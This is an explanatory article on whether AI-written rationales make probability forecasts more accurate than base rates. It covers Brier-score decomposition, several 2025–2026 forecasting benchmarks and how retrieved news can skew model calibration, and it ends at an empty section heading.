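# Do AI-written rationales make forecasts more accurate than simple base rates?

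## Forecasts, base rates and written rationales

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely an event is, such as a 0.3 chance that a ceasefire will last until June. Most of the math for scoring these forecasts comes from meteorology. AI systems now produce forecasts on demand for questions about elections, wars, prices and scientific results. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the usual design as a general-purpose language model inside a scaffold, a program that uses prompts and tools to lead the model through a long research process. The best of these systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on standard questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

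An AI forecast usually comes with a written analysis, called a rationale. The forecasting platform Metaculus requires every bot in its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) to post a comment explaining its reasoning with each forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard of catastrophic risks, each model submits its probabilities with a short rationale and the key sources it relied on.

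Readers who receive a number with four pages of analysis tend to credit the analysis for the number, perhaps wrongly. The model could have reached the same figure from a rough estimate of how often such events happen, from one news article, or from a first guess that the analysis was then written to justify. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a baseline for comparison and a method for scoring forecasts.

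### Base rates and baselines

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened, and it can be used as a forecast without studying the particular case. For example, if 12 in 100 finance ministers leave office in any six-month period (an invented figure), the base-rate forecast that a particular minister will leave within six months is 0.12.

A base rate depends on the choice of comparison class. Ministers in shaky coalitions, for example, probably leave more often than ministers in general. A narrower class fits the case better but contains fewer past examples. Choosing the class well takes analysis, so base rates also appear inside rationales. The forecasting prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable test environments for AI forecasters, has the model establish the base rate first, to keep a vivid but unrepresentative story from dominating. *Measuring Judgment Quality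 in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts forming a comparison class and deriving a base rate as one form of statistical reasoning.

Researchers compare AI systems with a much cruder base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) draws 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and gives every question in a period the same probability, the share of that period's questions that resolved yes. This constant ignores the content of the questions. It is a baseline, a simple reference forecast that a system must beat to show skill. Other baselines include a market price and the assumption that things will stay as they are.

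A simple baseline can score higher than a careful forecaster. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, 96.6% of them correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who said "no tornado" every time would have been right in 98.2% of cases. Finley's forecasts were still informative. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reprints the counts, which show that tornadoes occurred in 28 of the 100 cases where Finley forecast one and in only 23 of the 2,703 where he forecast none. A tornado was therefore about 33 times as likely after a warning as without one. The percentage of correct forecasts did not show this difference, and the episode started a search for better measures.

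### Scoring the number

The standard measure today is the Brier score. Code each outcome o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the squared distance from the stated probability p, and average over all N questions:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who gives every event a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.

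Why squares? Take a group of questions to which a forecaster gives the same probability P, and let f be the fraction that resolve yes. The average score in the group is

f(1 − P)² + (1 − f)P² = f(1 − f) + (P − f)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when P equals f, so forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) regard being proper as more fundamental than being equitable. Brier warned that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, "is fooling nobody but himself", and advised anyone with no skill at all to state the long-run frequency.

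A raw Brier score says little until one knows how hard the questions were. If 2% of the events happen, a constant 0.02 scores below 0.02. The skill score therefore divides by the baseline's score:

Skill = 1 − BS / BS(baseline)

The Brier skill score is the fraction by which the forecaster's Brier score is lower than the baseline's. A score of 0 means the forecaster did as well as the baseline, 1 means the forecasts were perfect, and a negative score means the forecaster did worse than the baseline.

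Two different abilities go into a good score. One is calibration: among the events that a forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% should happen. The other is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Allan Murphy found in 1973 how to separate their contributions. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Group k holds nₖ questions, all with the probability Pₖ, and a fraction fₖ of them resolve yes. Let b be the overall fraction of yes. Then

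BS = REL − RES + UNC

where

REL = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)²

RES = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²

UNC = b(1 − b)

Reliability (REL) is the average penalty for stating probabilities that differ from the observed frequencies, so a high value is bad despite the name. Resolution (RES) measures how far the groups differ from the overall rate, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty (UNC) depends only on the questions and equals the score of a constant forecast at the base rate.

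The formula follows from the one for a single group. Averaging the penalties (P − f)² over all groups gives REL. The remaining term, the average of f(1 − f), is the variance of outcomes within groups. The total variance of the outcomes (UNC) is the variance within groups plus the variance between groups (RES), so the remaining term equals UNC − RES. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) expresses the terms as variances in this way.

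Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more practical interpretation, based on the scores of three sets of forecasts: the forecasts as issued, a recalibrated version that replaces each stated probability with the frequency that actually followed it, and the constant base rate. Reliability is the issued score minus the recalibrated score, which measures how much the forecaster lost by misstating probabilities. Resolution is the base rate's score minus the recalibrated score, which measures how much the forecaster gained by separating more likely events from less likely ones. The skill score relative to the base rate is (RES − REL) / UNC, so a forecaster beats the base rate only when resolution exceeds reliability.

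### One hundred questions

Take 100 yes-or-no questions of which 15 resolve yes. A constant forecast of 0.15 scores 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275.

Now a forecaster studies the questions and picks out 20 that look likelier than the rest. Ten of the 20 resolve yes, as do 5 of the other 80, or 6.25%. The forecaster has shown discrimination, because the picked questions resolve yes eight times as often as the others. If the forecaster is also calibrated, and says 0.5 for the first group and 0.0625 for the second, the score is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.0586, or about 0.097. This is 24% lower than the baseline's score.

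Suppose instead that the research makes the forecaster overconfident, and they give the 20 picked questions a probability of 0.9. Ten of them score 0.01 each and ten score 0.81 each, an average of 0.41. The overall score rises to about 0.129, slightly worse than the constant forecast.

| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill against constant 0.15 | Skill against constant 0.5 |
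|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 for all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 | 0% | 49% |
| 0.5 for 20, 0.0625 for 80 | 0 | 0.0306 | 0.0969 | 24% | 61% |
| 0.7 for 20, 0.0625 for 80 | 0.0080 | 0.0306 | 0.1049 | 18% | 58% |
| 0.9 for 20, 0.0625 for 80 | 0.0320 | 0.0306 | 0.1289 | −1% | 48% |

The resolution column is the same for all three forecasters who sorted the questions, and so is any measure of pure ranking. A common one is the AUROC, which Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain as a bet in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. Applied to events, the bet is that a randomly drawn event that happened was given a higher probability than a randomly drawn event that did not. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, counting ties as half a win, and here it is 0.77 in all three rows. The forecasters differ in the probabilities they assigned, and a probability above about 0.89 for the picked group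 cancels everything gained by sorting.

Analysis can therefore contain information that could improve on the base rate's score, yet the resulting forecast can still score worse. Forecasters do overstate probabilities this much. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had said 80% or more. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives an artificial example in which a forecaster states the exact probability for five kinds of event but says 1 for a sixth kind whose true probability is 0.55. That forecaster scores worse than one who always forecasts the base rate. Finley's tornado forecasts also score worse than the base rate when read as probabilities of 1 and 0. If he had said 28% when he warned of a tornado and 0.85% when he didn't, his skill score would have been about 14%.

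The last column of the table shows that a weak baseline can make poor forecasts look skilled. Compared with a forecaster who always says 0.5, even the overconfident analyst has 48% skill, and a constant forecast that involves no analysis has 49%. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that a system can have negative skill against one unskilled reference and positive skill against another, so no single absolute benchmark exists.

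The constant base rate can be slightly too strong a benchmark, because nobody knows in advance exactly what share of a question set will resolve yes. In Brier's example it rained on 3 days of 10, and a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale; a forecaster using a historical rate of 0.2 would have scored 0.22. More often the benchmark is too weak. Siegert argues, in a paper on simplifying the decomposition, that the average frequency is often a poor reference where the data show trends or persistence, and that the right reference is the forecast people would fall back on if the system were unavailable. In the paper's example of European summer temperature forecasts, the measured resolution falls by almost half when a simple forecast from the previous summer replaces the long-run average. For AI forecasts the fallback is often a market price, where one exists, and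 that is usually much harder to beat than a constant.

### Three meanings of "rationale"

People use the word for at least three kinds of text, and the differences decide what the text could possibly do for the score.

In the first sense the rationale is reasoning that a model writes before it commits to an answer, its chain of thought. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the order as a pair of steps. With x for the question and everything else in the prompt, z for the text and y for the answer:

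z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z)

The model generates a rationale from the question, then generates a forecast from both the question and the rationale. The rationale can therefore change the forecast, but it may not do so in every case. Sarfati and colleagues caution that the chain of thought may not reflect the computation that produced the forecast, and Sun notes that a coherent trace can still be a justification after the fact.

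A rationale in the second sense is an explanation for a reader. Here the usual order is the reverse:

y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)

If a forecaster settles on a probability before writing the explanation, deleting the explanation does not change the forecast's Brier score. Karvetski and colleagues describe explanations written for readers, such as an intelligence analyst's memo or an investment committee's written thesis, though with human authors nobody can be sure whether the forecast or the explanation came first.

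The third sense is a summary of the evidence retrieved by a news search. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) describes a forecaster built around a "belief state", which consists of a probability and a structured summary of the evidence in ordinary language. Like a chain of thought, such a summary feeds into the forecast, but it also adds facts from outside the model. That complicates any ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures the change in performance. Removing the summary also removes those facts, so a drop in accuracy would not show that the analysis had mattered.

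Published rationales often mix all three. The Metaculus rule requires a comment explaining the reasoning but doesn't specify whether the bot writes it before or after choosing its forecast, so two comments that look alike may have been produced differently.

### Four ways a rationale might help

Writing a rationale might improve the model's own computation. Sun notes that researchers introduced chain of thought mainly to raise performance, and that it brought large gains in arithmetic, symbolic and multi-step problems. In those problems, later steps need the results of earlier ones. Some forecasting questions are similar. For example, if a treaty must pass three votes, each with an independent 0.8 chance, writing out the steps gets the model to about 0.51, when it might otherwise have answered 0.8. Other questions depend on one fact or on a sense of how similar situations usually end, and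 it is less obvious what writing more would help the model compute in those cases.

A rationale might improve a forecast by adding evidence. A model that has no information about this morning's resignation cannot account for it, and a rationale that mentions the resignation will make the forecast more accurate, provided the news predates the forecast. The improvement then comes from the fact itself, and a headline in the prompt might have helped as much as two pages on its significance.

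A written rationale might help a reader judge the forecast even if it doesn't change the number. In the example of the overconfident analyst, a reader who sees from the text that the 0.9s rest on thin evidence, and lowers them to 0.5, recovers the full 0.032 lost to overstatement. This works only if weak forecasts come with visibly weak reasons. It also depends on faithfulness, the degree to which the text reflects what determined the forecast, since a fluent argument can accompany a guess. Karvetski and colleagues point out that decision-makers can often tell when an explanation sounds detailed or persuasive, but that these qualities don't necessarily indicate accuracy.

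Finally, a rationale might help a reader make better decisions. Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished the quality of forecasts, or how well they match what happened, from their value, or how much decision-makers benefit from using them. Even among forecasts that are only numbers, the one with lower quality can have higher value. Suppose that protection against each of the 100 possible events costs 1 and an unprotected event costs 5, so that protection is worth buying when the probability is above 0.2. A reader who follows the constant forecast of 0.15 never buys protection and loses 75. A reader who follows the overconfident analyst protects against the 20 picked cases and loses 20 + 25 = 45, even though the analyst has a worse Brier score. If protection costs 3 instead, the analyst's reader loses 85 and the other reader still loses 75.

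A rationale can give readers useful information that the probability alone does not. Suppose two reports both give a 0.2 chance that a supplier will fail this year, but one also explains that the risk comes from a loan due in September. Both forecasts will get the same score, but a buyer who reads the explanation can wait until August to pay for a second supplier.

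## How far AI forecasts beat simple baselines

A forecaster who beats a baseline has used information the baseline leaves out. Six baselines cover most comparisons, and each leaves out something different.

| Baseline | Information behind it | What a better score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | None | Some knowledge, perhaps only that most events in question do not happen |
| Always no | Most proposed changes fail to happen | An ability to spot some of the exceptions |
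| Constant base rate | The share of yes outcomes in the whole question set | An ability to tell likelier events from less likely ones |
| Reference class chosen for the question | How similar cases ended | Knowledge of this case beyond its type |
| Last known value | The latest reading and its usual variation | An ability to foresee change |
| Market price | Whatever the traders know | Information or judgment that the traders lack |

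Always forecasting "no" gives a Brier score equal to the share of questions that resolve yes, so it beats always forecasting 50% only when that share is below a quarter. Forecasting the question set's own base rate every time scores at least as well as either.

A constant base rate gives every question the same forecast, so a system can beat it just by recognising the type of question. Suppose half the questions in a set ask whether a leader will resign, which happens in 10% of cases, and half ask whether a product will launch on schedule, which happens in 50%. A constant forecast of 0.3 gets a Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who gives each question the rate for its type scores 0.17, a skill of 19%, without knowing anything about a particular leader or product. The base rate of a reference class chosen for each question is therefore a much harder baseline to beat.

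The last known value has to be converted into a probability before it can serve as a baseline. Suppose a share trades at 103, the question is whether it will trade above 100 in a month, and its monthly changes have a standard deviation of 6. The threshold is half a standard deviation below today's price, so a normal curve centred on that price gives a probability of about 0.69. A system that does no better than this adds no accuracy beyond what the current price and its usual variation provide.

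A market price is a demanding baseline only if the forecaster doesn't see it, because a system that sees the price can match it by repeating it.

### What models do with the question alone

In the Polymarket study, Li and colleagues asked six models for a probability on each question, giving them only its text and no search tool, news or market price. The scores below are for questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025, which they treat as later than the models' training data.

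| Model | Questions | Brier score | Base-rate score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,502 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,502 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,152 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,501 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,502 | 0.210 | 0.216 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,502 | 0.234 | 0.216 | −8% |

All four Claude models significantly beat the base rate. Qwen 32B was not significantly different from it, and the smaller Qwen 7B was significantly worse, so readers would have been more accurate giving the same number for every question than using Qwen 7B's forecasts. The newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions.

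A skill of 11–15% is less than the 19% in the invented example of resignations and launches, so the models could have achieved all of it by recognising types of question. The pattern of errors fits that explanation. On these later questions, the squared errors of the Claude models correlate at 0.75 on average, against 0.53 on questions from before 2025, and Li and colleagues suggest that the models were hedging towards a shared base rate. The models mostly lacked the information to tell the questions apart, and poor calibration was a smaller problem. For the Opus predictions, reliability was 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215, so perfect recalibration would have raised skill only from about 10% to 16%.

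The base rate in this comparison comes from the outcomes of the test questions, but this hindsight gave it only a small advantage. If "no" was the more common outcome in both periods, the study's figures imply that about 37% of the earlier questions resolved yes, compared with 31–32% of the later ones. A forecaster who applied the earlier rate to the later questions would have scored about 0.219, and against that baseline Opus 4.1's skill would rise from 15% to 16%.

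Another flaw that could have favoured the models is leakage, which occurs when a model under test has access to information from after the forecast date. The study lists January 2026 as the training cutoff for Sonnet 4.6, but at least 480 of the study's 1,152 "post-cutoff" questions had resolved by then, so the model's training data may have included some of the answers. Even so, Sonnet 4.6 did no better than Opus 4.1, which has the earliest listed cutoff of the four Claude models, March 2025.

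Scores by topic are harder to interpret because the study doesn't give a base rate for each topic. Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports, but if nearly all the weather questions resolved no, a constant forecast would also have scored well on them.

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Li and colleagues also expect internet access would improve the scores. The scores are best read as a measure of what that generation of models could do from memory.

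### The Kalshi study

An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025), found a less favorable result. It tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, that resolved in October or November 2025. The prompt told each model to be calibrated and to write out its reasoning first, including base rates. Forty percent of the questions resolved yes, so a constant forecast of 40% scored about 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than that.

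| Model | Brier score | Skill | "No" answers | Probabilities below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | 6% | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.339 | −41% | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.346 | −44% | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.347 | −45% | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.433 | −80% | 231 | 1 |

The last two columns cast doubt on the scores of the four models that wrote out their reasoning and still did worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, so those scores are weaker evidence against rationales than they appear. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", so a model that was 90% sure of "no" should have written 10. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one probability below 50%, so it probably wrote 90 in such cases, reporting its confidence in its own answer. When it gave 90% or more, the event happened 34%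 of the time, but its yes-or-no answers were right about 72% of the time. The other three models that did worse than the base rate show the same mismatch to a lesser degree. Claude Opus 4.5, the only model that beat the base rate, was also the only one that mostly followed the format.

If each number expressed confidence in the model's own answer, a rough calculation from Nel's reported average confidences puts the four losing models' scores between about 0.22 and 0.26, on either side of the base rate's score, instead of between 0.34 and 0.43. The models would still be overconfident. GPT-5.2, for example, was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time. But Li and colleagues cite the study as finding that most of the models did worse than a constant, and it does not establish that. Nel also concludes that extended reasoning hurts calibration, but this conclusion depends heavily on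 GPT-5.2's score.

The Kalshi data also allow a crude test against reference classes, because Nel lists the share of yes outcomes for nearly every category of question, such as 21% for elections and 60% for companies. A forecaster who gave every question the rate for its category would have scored about 0.224, slightly better than Opus 4.5. But that score benefits a lot from hindsight, because some categories hold fewer than ten questions. Correcting for this gives roughly 0.235. Opus 4.5 is then ahead, but its lead shrinks from about 0.014 to 0.008, and 300 questions are too few to distinguish a lead that small from luck.

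### Full systems against human experts

Systems that can search the web do much better. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. In tests for a difference in accuracy, the p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind. Finding no significant difference does not prove equal accuracy, and the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

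Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on the data questions by May. In July, Cassi's system ranked above them on the market questions. The institute considers the market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel, one-off events.

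The superforecasters in this comparison gave their forecasts in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that later answered other questions. It acknowledges that this extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. *Not So Fast* also points out that some "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really questions about data.

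Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts by having professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Its head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots scored −20.0, which means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had almost closed by spring 2026, when the ten best bots scored −1.25 against ten professionals on 99 questions. The bots could not copy the professionals' forecasts, which were hidden from them.

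*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the score was −0.26 by summer, a difference of about 0.3% in probability. The p-value was 0.935, so the result was very close to a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

The Metaculus Cup is open to everyone, and its results are much noisier. Alexander says a season has about fifty questions and involves a lot of luck. In spring 2026, two people finished ahead of an AI system from the company Preseen. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by August 20, AI systems held first place and five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, which was still under way. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove on their own that AI systems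 are equal to human forecasters.

The specialised systems may not keep their advantage for long. In November 2026 Alexander put general-purpose models only about six months behind them.

### The price in the prompt

Human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench see a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so parity on market questions is difficult to interpret. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, compared 527 entries with the market itself. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

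The benchmark compares each entry with the price on the due date, which no forecaster had in the prompt. Dominus describes the losing entries as worse than the older price they were shown, which is slightly easier to beat. On 3,175 questions, the older price scored 0.084 and the newer one 0.077, where lower is better. Submitting the older price would have matched or beaten 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard.

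The benchmark's operators also run their own models with and without the market price. ForecastBench reports an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for question difficulty, on which always answering 0.5 scores 50. These models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on balance the models' changes to it made the forecasts worse.

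Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters seem to add something to the market price. Each beat the due-date price in a test that ignored the other 525 entries. Dominus argues that ignoring them is legitimate because other people had already singled out these two. The argument holds for the superforecasters, who have been the human benchmark since 2024. They scored 0.083 against the market's 0.100 on the 57 market questions that have resolved, a skill of 17%. The argument is weaker for Cassi's system, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for its high rank on largely the same questions.

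Even if Cassi's lead is real, its system could have achieved most of its improvement over always forecasting 0.5 by copying the price in the prompt. On the benchmark's adjusted scale, where lower is better, always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25, repeating the price scores about 0.085, and Cassi's system scores about 0.055. Repeating the price would therefore achieve about 85% of the system's improvement. These scores don't show that the system copied the price, since it may have reached similar probabilities from the news.

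Older results from another benchmark look similar. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,367 events, three-quarters of them in sports, and gave each model the same news articles and current Kalshi prices. GPT-5, the best of the five models highlighted in the paper, scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. Bets based on GPT-5's forecasts returned 94 cents for every dollar. Several models beat the market when the outcome was still far off, but as news arrived near the end, market prices became more accurate faster than the models' forecasts did.

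The Financial Times tested an AI forecaster on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions going back to November 2024, and it did as well as the market but no better. According to the rationale for the April 2026 meeting, which Good Judgment quotes, the system "relied heavily on market-based trackers". If that account is accurate, the forecast was good largely because the market price was good, and any further analysis did little to improve it.

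### Why parity does not settle what the analysis contributes

Matching experts is evidence of skill. The Metaculus bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, and giving every question the same probability would not have tied with ten of the best forecasters on the site. But all these contests score only the probability. Yang and colleagues had each model write a short rationale with every forecast, but saved the text for later study and did not score it. Two systems could get identical scores even if one's rationale determined its forecast and the other's had no effect on it.

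The leading systems also combine many parts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before it produces a probability. Better news could explain the system's accuracy, and so could combining several forecasts, which can cancel out individual errors. Comparing the whole system with humans does not show which parts mattered.

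Expert forecasts don't reflect analysis alone either, because experts can also rely on market prices. Dominus quotes a superforecaster's rationale on ForecastBench: "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." An AI system that is as accurate as this forecaster may only have matched their use of a market price.

A comparison with a question-specific base rate would be more informative. The system would first name a reference class and its historical rate, and researchers would then score that rate and the final forecast on the same questions. None of the 2026 evaluations described here reports such a test, but there is reason to think the simple rate would do well. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that models may have an advantage on data questions because these reward looking up numbers and establishing base rates. De Neufville likewise thinks AI forecasters' main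 advantage is speed, which lets them ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates and detailed analysis where a person would have to rely on judgment.

De Neufville's own examples show how hard it is to tell from a rationale how much the research and the written reasoning each contributed to a forecast. For one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. Finding and translating such a document takes skill, but once the vote counts are in the prompt, a single line of arithmetic might give the same probability as several pages of discussion.

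## What retrieved information adds

In some tests, retrieved news makes forecasts more accurate. In others, models do worse with the news than without it.

### From question to forecast

Many forecasting systems gather evidence with a pipeline that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024. Lu and Zhang built a typical version in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026). Suppose the question is whether a finance minister will leave office by June 30.

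1. The model writes search queries, such as "finance minister resignation" and "coalition budget dispute". Lu and Zhang's system writes five and also searches for the question itself.
2. The program searches a database for articles from before the forecast date and returns the 20 that are closest in meaning.
3. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the program keeps those rated 4 or higher, up to ten.
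4. The model summarises the remaining articles in bullet points.
5. The model reads the summaries, writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. It does this five times, and the program takes the median.

Mistakes in the early steps carry forward. If every query mentions a resignation, the search may miss an article about the minister's new five-year plan, and later steps can't recover it. A summary can also leave out the one detail that mattered, such as the date of the budget vote. Good retrieval is partly a matter of analysis, because choosing queries and judging relevance take some understanding of the question.

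A retrieval-only system would gather evidence in the same way as the full system but write little or no reasoning before giving its probability. Comparing the two would show how much the written reasoning adds once the evidence is in the prompt. Few published forecasters work this way. Metaculus runs simple bots that search and then answer a prompt of about 30 lines, but the prompt includes instructions to give the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes and a scenario for each answer. One Metaculus bot labeled "research-only" finished tenth of 134 in fall 2025, but it is unclear from the label how much reasoning the bot's research tool wrote.

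*The Power of Simplicity in LLM-Based Event Forecasting* (Zhang, Abbood and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the definition by testing systems that look up data once and answer in a single step. Sarfati and colleagues' experiment fits it fully because they made a model answer immediately after reading its articles.

### When the prompt contains the answer

The largest reported effect of retrieved text comes from a July 2026 analysis by Sarfati and colleagues. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting. The model answers open-ended questions with a name or a short phrase, so its accuracy is measured as the share of correct answers. Each prompt includes passages from news articles, and another model judged whether those passages mentioned the correct answer in any wording.

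The forecaster was right 86–94% of the time when they did and 26–33% of the time when they did not. These ranges cover four sets of prompts, and the gap within each set was between 57 and 65 percentage points. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that good retrieval is critical to accurate forecasts.

But this is a correlation across different questions, and easy questions also tend to have better coverage. Suppose one question is who will win an election in which the incumbent leads by 30 points, and another is whom a football club will hire after sacking its coach. Nearly every article about the election names the eventual winner, but a model would probably name the same person without reading any of them. The new coach may not appear in any article, and would be hard to guess even with detailed information about the club. Comparing these two questions would show a large gap even if the articles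 had no effect on the model's forecasts. A causal test would compare forecasts on the same questions with and without the passages that contain the answer.

The analysis also treats different kinds of mention alike. A passage can list the right coach among six candidates or name that coach as the clear favourite, and the model has much less to work out in the second case.

Even if the mentions caused the whole gap, they would explain only a small part of this model's accuracy. On one of the test sets, the model was right about 37% of the time overall. That figure and the two accuracy ranges imply that only about one prompt in ten contained the answer, so the mentions would account for roughly 7 of the 37 percentage points.

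### Five hundred questions with and without news

Lu and Zhang compared forecasts made with and without retrieval on the same questions and got the opposite result. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3 8B, on 500 resolved yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, 15% of which had resolved yes. Retrieval drew on a database of 17.4 million news articles. In a third version of the pipeline, they used Qwen with a stricter relevance filter, at most five articles and a prompt that stressed base rates.

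The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the score each forecaster would have had with its average error subtracted from every forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average forecast | AUROC | Score without average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no retrieval | 0.159 | 0.33 | 0.707 | 0.127 |
| Qwen, retrieval | 0.250 | 0.49 | 0.722 | 0.134 |
| Qwen, retrieval, cautious version | 0.184 | 0.39 | 0.744 | 0.126 |
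| Hermes, no retrieval | 0.192 | 0.42 | 0.719 | 0.119 |
| Hermes, retrieval | 0.226 | 0.48 | 0.750 | 0.117 |
| Constant base rate | 0.127 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.127 |
| Market price | 0.074 | – | – | – |

Retrieval slightly improved both models' ability to rank the questions but made their Brier scores worse. Qwen's rose from 0.159 to 0.250, the score a forecaster gets by always answering 0.5. Every version scored worse than the constant base rate. Better forecasts were possible, since market prices on the same dates had a Brier score 42% lower than the base rate's.

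The average forecast explains most of the damage. Any Brier score is the sum of two parts:

BS = (average forecast − base rate)² + variance of the errors

For Qwen without retrieval, the first part is (0.33 − 0.15)², or 0.032. With retrieval it is (0.49 − 0.15)², or 0.116. The difference of 0.083 is about nine-tenths of the total increase. With this average error removed, all five versions score between 0.117 and 0.134, close to the base rate's score. This correction requires knowing the outcomes, and a fuller recalibration would probably favour the versions with retrieval a little more, because they rank the questions better. The news gave these models some predictive signal, but that improved their scores much less than the damage to their calibration worsened them.

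The cautious version recovered most of the loss. It changed both the prompt and the filter, so the scores don't show which change helped. Its forecasts were still too high, averaging 0.39, more than twice the share of questions that resolved yes.

### Why more articles raise the probability

In Lu and Zhang's data, the average forecast rises from 0.20 with no documents to 0.46 with three to five. Part of that increase may come from differences between the questions, because events that nobody writes about may be less likely to happen. But Qwen's average also rose from 0.33 to 0.49 on an identical set of questions, so the documents themselves must have raised it.

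One likely cause is lopsided news coverage. Journalists write about a minister who might resign but rarely about one who is staying in office. Searching for articles about the resignation and then filtering them for relevance to it makes the sample even more lopsided.

A relevant article can be weak evidence. It supports a forecast that an event will happen only to the extent that the article is more likely to appear if the event is coming than if it isn't. Suppose 15% of ministers leave, and newspapers speculate about a resignation in 90% of cases where the minister leaves and 60% of cases where the minister stays. The speculation then multiplies the odds of leaving by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the probability should rise from 15% to about 21%.

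In this invented example, the probability should still be 0.21 if five newspapers repeat the same rumour, because the copies add no evidence. A model that treats each copy as new evidence gets 0.37 after three articles and 0.57 after five. Lu and Zhang did not test this explanation, but such an error would produce the pattern they found. A forecaster could avoid it by starting from the base rate and considering how often the event fails to happen after such coverage. That takes reasoning, written or not, and 7-billion-parameter models may be poor at it.

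### How news misled larger models

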